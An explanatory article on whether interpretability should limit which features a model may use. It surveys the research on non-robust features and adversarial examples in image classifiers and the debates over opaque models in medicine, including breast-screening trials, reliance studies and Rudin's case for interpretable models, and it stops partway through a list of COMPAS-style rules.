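# Which features a model may use: interpretability as a limit in medicine, security and low-stakes applications

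## What features a model learns, and why people may not recognise them

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which people can understand what a model's output is based on. Most discussion of it concerns explaining how an existing model reached an answer, but a demand for interpretability can also limit which patterns a model may use. A hospital or a regulator might insist that a model rely only on patterns that a competent person can name and check, which would mean giving up some patterns that predict well. People disagree about whether that loss is worth accepting. Some would allow any pattern that predicts reliably, some want serious decisions to be based on what people can check, and some would let the answer vary with the setting and the stakes.

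A model here is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build one that tells cats from dogs, developers collect thousands of photographs, attach the right answer (the label) to each, and run a procedure that gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until its answers match the labels as often as possible. They then test it on photographs not used in training. Nobody tells the procedure to look for whiskers or any other feature, so the model can learn to use anything in the pixels that helps it match the labels.

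A feature is anything a model computes from its input and uses to predict, whether or not a person could name it. It differs from an input variable, which is a single recorded item such as age or a blood test result. A feature may repeat one input variable or combine thousands of pixels. A recognisable feature is one that a person competent in the field can name and check in the input. Ordinary training does not select for recognisable features.

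Since about 2013, researchers have known that they can take a photograph that an image model classifies correctly, change its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and get a wrong answer. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is called a perturbation. Most accounts treated the effect as a defect, caused by models memorising quirks of a limited training set or by the geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed instead that the perturbation changes a feature that people do not see but that predicts the label on new images.

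### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for the simplest case, in which each input $x$ belongs to one of two classes, labelled $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. How furry an animal looks would count, and so would a sum over pixels that nobody could describe. To make features comparable, they rescale each one so that its average over the data is 0 and its average square is 1.

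- A feature is *useful* if it rises and falls with the label: $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. The left side is the average of label times feature, which after the rescaling works as a correlation.
- A feature is *robustly useful* if it still goes with the label after the worst permitted change to the input: $\mathbb{E}[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)] \ge \gamma$ for some $\gamma > 0$. Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes, and the infimum picks the one that does most damage.
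- A feature is *useful but non-robust* if its $\rho$ is clearly above zero and yet no $\gamma$ of zero or more satisfies the condition for robustness.

A feature can be robust only against a particular set of changes, $\Delta$, and someone has to choose which changes count as small enough to include. In most of this research, $\Delta$ contains every change to the pixels whose total size, measured as a distance, stays under a limit $\varepsilon$.

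Usefulness under attack is easiest to calculate for features that are weighted sums of the input. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that for these features it equals the ordinary correlation with the label minus the largest shift an attacker can cause. In an invented example, feature A has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and an attacker can shift it by at most 0.1, which leaves 0.7, so A is robust. Feature B has a correlation of 0.5, but an attacker can shift it by up to 1.5, which leaves −1.0. B is useful but non-robust, because under attack it points to the wrong class on average.

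Now consider what training does with the pair. A simple classifier gives each feature a weight $w_f$, adds up the weighted features and a constant $b$, and answers with the sign of the total. Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss, a number that falls as the total agrees with the label:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L_\theta(x,y)\right], \qquad L_\theta(x,y) = -\,y\,\Big(b + \sum_f w_f\, f(x)\Big)$$

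The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights and the constant $b$ together. If both classes are equally common, $b$ averages out. With a weight of 1 on each feature, the average agreement is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, and without B it is 0.8. Ordinary training gives weight to B because B correlates with the label and the formula depends only on that correlation.

Adversarial training replaces the objective with another:

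$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Adversarial training finds the weights that do best when every input has first undergone the permitted change that hurts most. If the attacker can shift A and B fully at the same time, A alone scores 0.7, but the two features together score 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3. A negative weight on B does not help, because the attacker then shifts B the other way and B's correlation also counts against the score (−0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0). The best weight for B is therefore zero, so adversarial training drops it.

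Real networks have no such list of features, so developers approximate the inner maximum with a short search. Ilyas and colleagues took seven steps per image, each in the direction that raised the loss, and then updated the model on the altered image. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and frog. Their ordinary model classified 95.25% of unaltered test images correctly and 0% of images under attack with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The adversarially trained model classified 90.83% and 70.90% correctly, so it lost about 4.4 points of ordinary accuracy but was far more accurate under attack. These figures are from 2019 and cover one network design, and later methods may have narrowed the gap.

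With less extreme numbers, adversarial training weakens a feature instead of removing it. Ilyas and colleagues proved this for an idealised problem with two bell-shaped clouds of points, one per class. An ordinary fit recovers the true centre and the true spread of each cloud. An adversarial fit recovers the same centre but overstates the spread, according to

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

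where $\Sigma_*$ is the true spread, $I$ is a spread equal in all directions, and $\lambda$ shrinks as the attacker grows stronger. Put $\lambda = 10$ for illustration. A direction with a true variance of 1 gets a fitted variance of about 1.19, hardly a change. A direction with a true variance of 0.01 gets about 0.137, nearly fourteen times too much. Since the classifier weights each direction by the inverse of its variance, the narrow direction loses most of its influence. Narrow directions are the ones that predict precisely and that a small push can overturn. Adversarial training thus works as a prior, a preference imposed on the model before it meets the data, and the person who sets $\varepsilon$ decides how strong the preference is. The loss of accuracy is not a law, either. The same paper describes a distribution on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust,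 but only adversarial training finds it.

### A model trained on images that look mislabelled

If non-robust features are predictive, a model with little else to learn from should still do well on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in six steps.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original training images.
2. For each of these images they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class on to the next one in the list.
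3. They altered the image slightly, within $\varepsilon = 0.5$ for CIFAR-10, so that the classifier put it in the target class. To a person a dog still looked like a dog.
4. They replaced the correct label with the target. The picture of a dog might now carry the label "ship".
5. They trained a new model, from scratch, on the altered images with their new labels.
6. They tested the new model on the original test images, unaltered and with correct labels.

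They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs sorted into nine groups of animals. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

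A person who studied the altered training set would learn nothing true about dogs and ships, but the model learned features from it that also worked on unaltered photographs.

The fixed rule gives lower accuracy but stronger evidence. With random targets, the visible shape of a dog appears with every label about equally often, so it is merely uninformative. With the fixed rule, dog shapes always appear with the same wrong label, and a model that relied on shape would be wrong about nearly every test image. Ilyas and colleagues scored their model against both the true labels and the shifted ones. It agreed with the true labels on 43.7% of test images and with the shifted ones on 16.2%. As a control, they repeated the construction with an adversarially trained classifier in step 1, whose perturbations should carry few non-robust features. The resulting model had learned to associate shapes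 with the wrong labels, and it agreed with the true labels on 5.8% of images and with the shifted ones on 65.5%.

In a companion experiment, the team rebuilt each training image to keep, as far as possible, only the features that an adversarially trained model responded to, and then trained a new model on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way. That model classified 85.4% of normal test images correctly. Under a weak attack ($\varepsilon = 0.25$), its accuracy was 48.2%, compared with 4.49% for a model trained on the original images. Removing features from the data had therefore provided some of the robustness that adversarial training gives. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs* also suggests that one altered image often fools several separately trained models because the non-robust features are in the data and different models learn similar ones. Across five network designs, those that learned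 most from the mislabelled images were also the easiest to fool with adversarial examples made for another model. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the mislabelling experiment to medical images.

### Why a limit would have to enter at training

Ilyas and colleagues concluded from these results that as long as a model relies on features people cannot recognise, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to what the model used. Suppose a model classifies a picture as a cat partly because of a faint pattern in the pixels that no person can make out. A faithful explanation has to include that pattern, which will mean nothing to the reader. An explanation that points only to the ears makes sense to the reader but leaves out part of what produced the answer. Ilyas and colleagues also argue that methods that tidy up an explanation after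 training, so that it looks sensible, hide features the model depends on. An explanation that is both faithful and meaningful therefore requires changing what the model learns, by building human preferences into the training.

Aleksander Mądry, one of the six researchers, makes the point more bluntly in his lecture slides, *Are All Features Created Equal?*, where he writes that there is "no hope for interpretable models without intervention at training time". He presents adversarial training as one such intervention. The slides compare heat maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an answer, for an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one. He reports that robust models come closer to human perception.

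The argument's logic holds, but the experiments do not establish one of its premises, that people cannot recognise the features involved. They show that certain features are predictive and that small changes can flip them. Ilyas and colleagues infer the premise from how little the images change, but somebody might still learn to describe a pattern that nobody notices in a photograph. The conclusion also covers only where a limit on features would have to enter if people want one, not whether they should want one. Mądry ends his slides by asking how much we value human alignment and interpretability.

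### Objections and replies

In August 2019 the online machine learning journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered each one in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Gabriel Goh of OpenAI raised the most direct challenge to the mislabelling experiment. He suspected that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features, so that the new model learned something recognisable after all. To measure this, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple linear model on only ten provably robust features, using the randomly relabelled images, and tested it on CIFAR-10. It reached 23.5% accuracy, which he compares with a total of 88% and calls a weak lower bound.

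The 88% should be read with caution because it matches the figure Ilyas and colleagues give for Restricted ImageNet, whereas they give 63.3% for CIFAR-10, the dataset Goh used. Robust features' share of the accuracy would be larger if measured against 63.3%, although guessing alone would yield 10 of the 23.5 points. Either way, the random-target result overstates what non-robust features achieve alone. With fixed targets, Goh found no leakage. His linear model scored 6.81%, below chance, and he judged it plausible that non-robust features drive most of the accuracy there. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target version to avoid leakage. A small change to an image can make an uninformative robust feature slightly favour the new label, but it cannot reverse a robust feature that already strongly indicates the old one.

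Goh also argued that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature is flawed, because a blend of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can meet it, even though only the robust part is useful. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their theory allows such blends but said their experiment rules them out. If the features were blends, the perturbation would flip only the useless part, so the model would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label and fail on the test images. In 2019 there was still no definition that separated such blends from features that are useful and non-robust in themselves.

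*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that some adversarial examples contain nothing worth learning. Nakkiran's method searches for a perturbation that fools one model while ten others, trained on the same task, still see the true class. He found many such perturbations. They fooled the target model 99.3% of the time but a newly trained model only 1.7% of the time, whereas the usual kind fooled a newly trained model 82.5% of the time. When he used them in the mislabelling experiment, the effect vanished. The new model got 2.8% of the true labels right and agreed with the shifted labels on 70.8%. He also built a toy problem in which no direction in the data is fragile. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with some noise and one label in ten wrong. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels could be fooled by a perturbation of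 0.01, where a sensible classifier would withstand 0.9.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted all of this. They wrote that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, only that fixing the bugs will not eliminate the problem, because some adversarial examples exploit predictive features. A limit that stops a model from using those features also removes useful predictive information, whereas repairing a bug does not.

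Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new model merely copied the old one through its labels. The reply was that a kind of copying does occur, but it works across different network designs, so the new model must be copying the old one's features, as originally claimed, rather than its weights.

Later work has cast more doubt on the idea that the features are alien to people. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suspected that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They trained a model on images with fixed wrong targets, so that relying on robust features would mislead it, and tested it on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the non-robust features were unrelated to visible shapes, the model should have scored below chance. It scored between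 21.8% and 24.4% on nine classes of animals, where chance is 11.1%, but only 11.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. Both results support their suspicion and weaken the inference about explanations, since a person might come to understand a feature that responds to whiskers.

The size of the original effect also varies between laboratories. With fixed targets on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues reported 43.7% accuracy, Nakkiran got 33.2% with a smaller network and a stronger perturbation, and Springer and colleagues got 21.9%. Every figure is above chance, so the effect looks real, but it is much less certain how much of a normal model's accuracy it accounts for.

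Another objection is that predicting labels is too easy a test for a feature. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features also help models that learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden patches of a picture or removing noise. They trained on images stripped down to robust or non-robust features, compared each result with training on full images, and took the worst ratio over four training methods. Robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust ones 0.307 on CIFAR-10, and 0.672 and 0.134 on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also doubt the robust features, because a network trained with labels on the supposedly robust images kept only 3.52% accuracy under a stronger attack.

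Not everyone needs features to meet their standard for "real". Someone who runs a classifier cares whether its features predict well on its task, and the 2023 results don't overturn the finding that non-robust features do. The results matter more to a reader who thinks a feature should capture something about the object itself, because they are evidence that non-robust features capture rather little about it.

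Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly refined the division between bugs and features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not directly use them, much as Nakkiran proposed. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. A network often represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for them overlap, and a change along one also affects others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes this overlap as a rival explanation. If superposition accounts for much of the problem, part of the fragility comes from how a model stores its features, and a rule about which features it may use would miss that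 part. The data would still matter, because correlations in the input constrain how the features overlap.

*Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and offers evidence that non-robust features cause the standard models' errors. This is evidence against a common defence of non-robust features, that they do harm only when someone attacks. The finding concerns only a subset of images, and standard models may still do better on average, as in the CIFAR-10 figures above.

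### Non-robust, shortcut and unrecognisable

The disputes would be easier to follow if writers distinguished three properties. A non-robust feature is one that a small change to the input can disrupt. A shortcut predicts well in the training data for a reason that fails when conditions change. An unrecognisable feature is one that no competent person can name and check. Researchers often confuse these properties. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three definitions of "shortcut" in use: a feature that fails under distribution shift (a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on), a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that is adversarially brittle. The third definition makes "shortcut" another word for "non-robust".

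Each property can occur without the others. If Springer and colleagues are right, a model can learn a non-robust feature from a cat's whiskers. This feature is not a shortcut, because cats have whiskers in every setting, and a person can name it, although such a small patch may look meaningless on its own.

Shortcuts are often easy to see. In one test set for image models, the colour of each handwritten digit correlates with its class, and models learn the colour before the shape. Anyone can see the colour, and no tiny change to the image turns red into green. Mądry describes a model for skin tumours that was more likely to call a tumour malignant if the photograph contained a ruler.

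A feature can be unrecognisable to people without having any other fault. Imagine a weighted sum of forty blood results that tracks a disease in every hospital. Measurement error barely changes it and its link to the disease is sound, but no clinician could say what the total represents. Examples from images are less clear-cut. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer's comment in *Distill* showed that models can classify pictures from fine, high-frequency detail that looks meaningless to people. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the example and agreed that small pixel changes are only a fraction of the changes models should withstand.

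A remedy for one property may not fix the others. Adversarial training against small pixel changes would discourage a model from using the whisker patch but not the ruler, since no small change to the pixels removes a ruler. It might well not discourage use of the blood score either. A rule that allows only recognisable features would exclude the blood score but not the ruler, although someone reviewing the list of features would at least have a chance to notice the ruler and remove it.

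## First view: any feature that predicts reliably may be used

People who hold the first view would let a model use the score built from forty blood results. They think a model may use any feature that predicts well when tested, and that it matters little whether anyone can name the feature. Most of them write about medicine, where wrong answers mean missed cancers and needless procedures.

### Medicine already uses what it cannot explain

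In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Alex John London observes that health professionals routinely overrate their skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue actuarial methods, which calculate a forecast from recorded data. In 2019 he extended this into an argument against requiring explanations, based on medicine's record. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Relying on plausible theories has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that this was false.

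London adds that a doctor's judgement is often as hard to inspect as a neural network. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in a drug trial, the doctor has to estimate how the drug will act. The doctor bases this estimate on associations that he or she may be unable to put into words and that an equally qualified colleague might not share.

If medicine accepts all this, London argues, it has no good reason to reject a more accurate model because nobody can understand it. Rejecting it would harm patients, since a less sensitive model misses more disease and a less specific one sends more healthy people for further tests. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026), which argues against this view, quotes London's conclusion that putting explainability before accuracy is "unwarranted in domains where our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking".

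London applies this view even to a much-discussed pneumonia model. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it. London replies that the network was right about who is likely to die under current practice, which is the question its data could answer. It would be wrong only if someone used it to decide who needs care most. He would restrict each model to the task it was tested on, as regulators do when they approve a drug for particular conditions, without restricting which features it uses.

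Doctors could trust a drug without knowing its mechanism because trials that gave it to some patients and not others had shown that it caused the improvement. A high score on stored test data shows only that a model's features were correlated with the right answers in those data. London accepts this and asks for tests on several data sets, prospective trials against standard care and continued checks after deployment. The comparison with drugs therefore supports opaque models that have passed such trials, but gives little support to the many that have only a good test score.

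### Reliability as a reason to believe a result

London's argument is about consequences for patients. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask the prior question of what entitles a doctor to believe an output that nobody can trace. They answer with computational reliabilism, which holds that people may believe a result if a reliable process produced it. In their hypothetical example, a system calculates doses of chemotherapy. If the system is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right, even though they cannot reconstruct the calculation.

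The definition they adopt compares two probabilities. Let $T$ stand for "the next set of results is trustworthy", $R$ for "a reliable process produced these results" and $L$ for "an unreliable process produced trustworthy results so far by luck". Then

$$P(T \mid R) > P(T \mid L)$$

Two systems can have the same record to date, and only the reliable one gives grounds for trusting what comes next. A test score alone cannot tell them apart, so Durán and Jongsma list four indicators of reliability:

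- verification and validation, which compare a system's output with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which asks whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge, meaning the judgements of people competent in the field

None of the four requires looking inside the model. Durán and Jongsma doubt that looking inside would help, because the usual way to explain an opaque model is to run a second program that reports which variables mattered. A doctor then has to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque or leave out something important. This is a good argument against post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a model that used only recognisable features from the start, since such a model needs no second program. Durán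 and Jongsma's only comment on that option is that building interpretable models might defeat the purpose of having AI.

They also waver on transparency. They present computational reliabilism as not requiring it, but later in the same article they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an opaque model is reliable. If the later statement is right, someone has to know at least part of what the model uses.

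Buijsman reports that Krishnan (2020) considers and rejects three reasons for demanding explanations. The first is that decision-makers need explanations to justify their beliefs. Krishnan gives the reliabilist answer that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The second is that only explanations can expose discrimination. She answers that anyone who can see how a model's decisions fall across groups can find a bias, and that developers have techniques for reducing it that work on opaque models. The third is that a person's judgement is hard to combine with a model's output when the two disagree. Here she thinks it is enough to know which features the system considered.

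Krishnan's second answer works only for groups that somebody has recorded. A hospital that never records which language its patients speak cannot compare its model's errors by language. Her answer also doesn't address whether a decision made on unexplained grounds is fair to the person it concerns, even when errors are spread evenly across groups.

### A limit on features inside the view

Taken literally, "any feature that predicts reliably" would allow some alarming models. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to label people as criminal or non-criminal. About 1,120 of the photographs showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, gives the network's AUC as 0.954. The AUC is the chance that a model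 ranks a randomly chosen member of one class above a randomly chosen member of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. Durán describes the result as about 95% of faces classified correctly, which is a different quantity. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the photographs.

Durán rejects the model however accurate it is. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge connects being a criminal with the shape of a face. His version of reliability includes technical performance, fit with established science, and acceptance by the relevant communities after debate and replication. By this standard the network is unreliable, and its output does not justify believing that a person is a criminal.

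This limits which features a model may use. Because of what experts know, a model may not predict criminality from facial features, however well it scores on tests. London and Durán both hold the first view, but London asks for empirical testing and distrusts theory, while Durán lets theory overrule a test. Aspirin would have met London's standard in 1950. It is unclear whether it would have met Durán's, because he doesn't specify how much support expert knowledge must give. He says only that his indicators come in degrees and that none of them is decisive alone.

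Experts can easily reject the criminality model without knowing what it computes, because its only input is a face. Most medical cases are harder. A dermatologist would approve of predicting skin cancer from photographs of skin, which is what Mądry's model did, but it relied partly on rulers in the pictures. Nobody can apply Durán's standard to the ruler without finding out that the model uses it. His limit therefore works well for judging inputs but poorly for judging the features a model computes from an acceptable input, unless people can identify those features.

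Shortcuts should fail a different part of Durán's test. He treats reliability as a tendency to give true results across an appropriate range of cases, and one of the technical signs he lists is tolerance to a change of setting. He also allows that a system may be reliable only locally, as with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. A model that depends on one hospital's habits would look unreliable as soon as someone tested it elsewhere, and the tester wouldn't need to identify the feature at fault. The phrase "most of the time" remains a weakness, because a model can be right most of the time and still make rare but very serious errors.

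### Breast screening, the best-tested case

The first view depends on examples of opaque models improving care in trials, and the largest body of evidence comes from breast screening. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned women in a Swedish screening programme to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each set of X-ray images. In the other, a program called Transpara first scored the images from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The readers could see the program's output. Transpara is a neural network, so its developers did not list the features it should use. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that it has US Food and Drug Administration approval and the European CE mark. Regulators therefore did not require this product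 to use features that a person had specified.

An interim analysis covered 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of trials of AI in clinical work, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.1 in the standard group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = .052). Radiologists recalled 2.2% of the women in the AI-supported group and 2.0% in the standard group for more tests, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

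Later results were stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading work for radiologists. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit, not overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, were 12% less frequent in the supported group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was significantly higher.

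These results are good, but they have limits that matter to the argument. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published from 2015 to 2025, points out that the evidence for higher detection comes from one randomised trial of one system in one country. The review also lists interval cancers as an open question. The MASAI figures have since partly answered it, but no trial has yet reported results on deaths. Across the studies the review pooled, models working alone had an average AUC of about 0.89, but in a new setting the figure could plausibly be between 0.73 and 0.96. A screening programme therefore cannot assume that a model will do as well on its own patients.

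A trial result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. MASAI used Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on past examinations. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. The newer version did better by this measure, but the trial could not have shown this, and an update could also make a model worse. A hospital that relies on testing alone therefore has to test again after each change.

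The comparison of versions hints that these networks may use signs that radiologists cannot see. Both versions gave the top score of 10 to about 45% of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening had not caught. Perhaps the network picked up patterns that no person recognises, but it may also have noticed ordinary signs that tired readers overlooked. The 45% figure also means little without the share of healthy women who score 10. MASAI shows that an opaque model can improve screening, but not that the improvement depended on features people cannot name, because it compared the network with no network and did not include a model restricted to recognisable features.

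### Accurate models and worse decisions

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Thomas Grote treats opacity as a problem only so far as it threatens a model's ability to work in new settings or the ability of clinicians and models to make good decisions together. Buijsman's objection concerns these joint decisions. He accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, but replies that a model's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions made with it. In high-stakes work, a person usually makes the decision and may ignore the model's good advice or follow its bad advice.

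The studies he cites contain both failures. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive and paid them extra for correct answers. Participants first decided alone, then saw the answer of a system that was 86% accurate and could change their own. By Buijsman's account, they scored 55.5% without the system and 53.9% with it, so a much more accurate adviser did not help them. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, but this reluctance to switch does not fully explain the result. If they had switched in 28% of disagreements regardless of who was right, and their mistakes had been unrelated to the system's, their score should have risen by about nine points. Either they switched in the wrong cases or the system was less than 86% accurate on the reviews they saw.

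Dell'Acqua (2022) found the opposite failure among 181 professional recruiters who assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. They spent less time on the task and clicked less, apparently because the better system made effort seem unnecessary. Other experiments suggest that people are generally poor at judging how much to rely on a model. Yin and colleagues (2019) told some participants that a model was 95% accurate and others that it was 60% accurate. The first group agreed with it 81% of the time and the second 75%. In a study of 758 business consultants, those who used GPT-4 on a problem it lacked the context for gave answers 23% worse than those who worked alone. A short training session made the decline larger, 29% compared with 16% for users without training.

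That last result counts against Durán and Jongsma's reliance on training. They never claimed that a reliable output settles what to do. If a model predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, one doctor may reasonably give antibiotics at once, while another may reasonably wait for symptoms because of the drugs' side effects. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they add that physicians should be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and should guard against overreliance. The experiments suggest that this is hard, although most of them involved lay people or business tasks, and a radiologist who reads images every day may do better.

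### Limit the features or change the role?

None of these failures depended on which features the model used. The recruiters relaxed because the system was usually right, and they might have relaxed just as much if an equally accurate system had used recognisable features. Buijsman's evidence supports a limit on features only if we also assume that people would rely on models more sensibly if they understood them, and that they can understand only models with recognisable features.

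The evidence for the first addition is mixed. In several studies, researchers showed people an importance score for each feature, or told them what change to the input would have altered the answer, and performance improved little or not at all. This counts against Krishnan's suggestion that it is enough to know what the system considered. Buijsman notes that participants in such studies were also no better at predicting what the system would do, and infers that the explanations did not explain its behaviour. He may be right, since Ilyas and colleagues argued that no explanation of a model with unrecognisable features can be both faithful and meaningful. Results were better where researchers designed the explanation to make checking easier. Spatola (2024) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that gave answers either with or without explanations. People who got no explanations relied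 on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped.

The second addition is weaker still, because a person can often check an answer without knowing how a model reached it. Someone can verify the solution to a puzzle step by step even if the chatbot found it another way. In such a case, evidence about the answer protects the decision, and the model can provide that evidence whatever features it uses.

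Buijsman proposes moving the opaque model away from the final decision instead of limiting its features, and he gives three examples. One system for suspected sepsis suggests hypotheses and further tests, and the clinician makes the diagnosis from test results that any clinician understands. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast-screening study, the model and the radiologists read the images independently, and a suspicious result from the model could send a case for further review. A health insurer let a model approve high-scoring claims and sent the rest to employees, who assessed them without AI. In each arrangement, a person can explain the decision that most needs explaining.

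Leaving the final decision to a clinician does not always settle which features a model may use. The clinician can explain a sepsis diagnosis from the test results, but not why the system never proposed a different test. In MASAI, the network's score determined which women had their images read by a second radiologist. Whenever a model acts alone, even on a preliminary step, the features it uses affect people without anyone checking those features.

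Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite the difficulties of relying on it, there is no outcome-based argument for replacing it with a less accurate process that people can explain. MASAI seems to meet this condition. The radiologists saw the network's output while they made a closely related judgement, which is the arrangement he distrusts, and they found more cancers.

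The first view's case against limiting which features a model may use depends on how much the limit would reduce accuracy. London assumes that accuracy would fall, but Buijsman cites several comparisons that showed no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. If a model limited to recognisable features predicts as well as an opaque one, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque one.

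## Second view: serious decisions should rest on features people can check

People who hold the second view want any decision that can seriously harm someone, such as a diagnosis or a refusal of bail, to rest on features that a competent person can name and check. Some reply to London that relying on such features does not usually reduce accuracy. Others say that patients and defendants are owed more than an accurate output. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that machine learning developed on low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and placing online advertisements, where errors do little harm, whereas in high-stakes work even one false positive or false negative may be unacceptable.

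### Rudin's case against the trade-off

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should make models for serious decisions interpretable from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form. For example, it may use only a few variables, or its predicted risk may have to rise whenever a certain variable rises. She offers no general definition of interpretability because the right restriction depends on the field.

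Rudin distrusts post-hoc explanations because they can't be fully faithful. An explanation that matched the model on every input could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. An explanation may also predict the model's outputs well but name the wrong features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

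She calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her claim is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as ages, diagnoses and test results, where she finds that simple and complicated methods usually perform about equally well on well-prepared data. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the models, they were able to find and correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

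COMPAS provides her best-known comparison. It needs more than 130 items of information about a person. A program called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- someone with more than three earlier offences.

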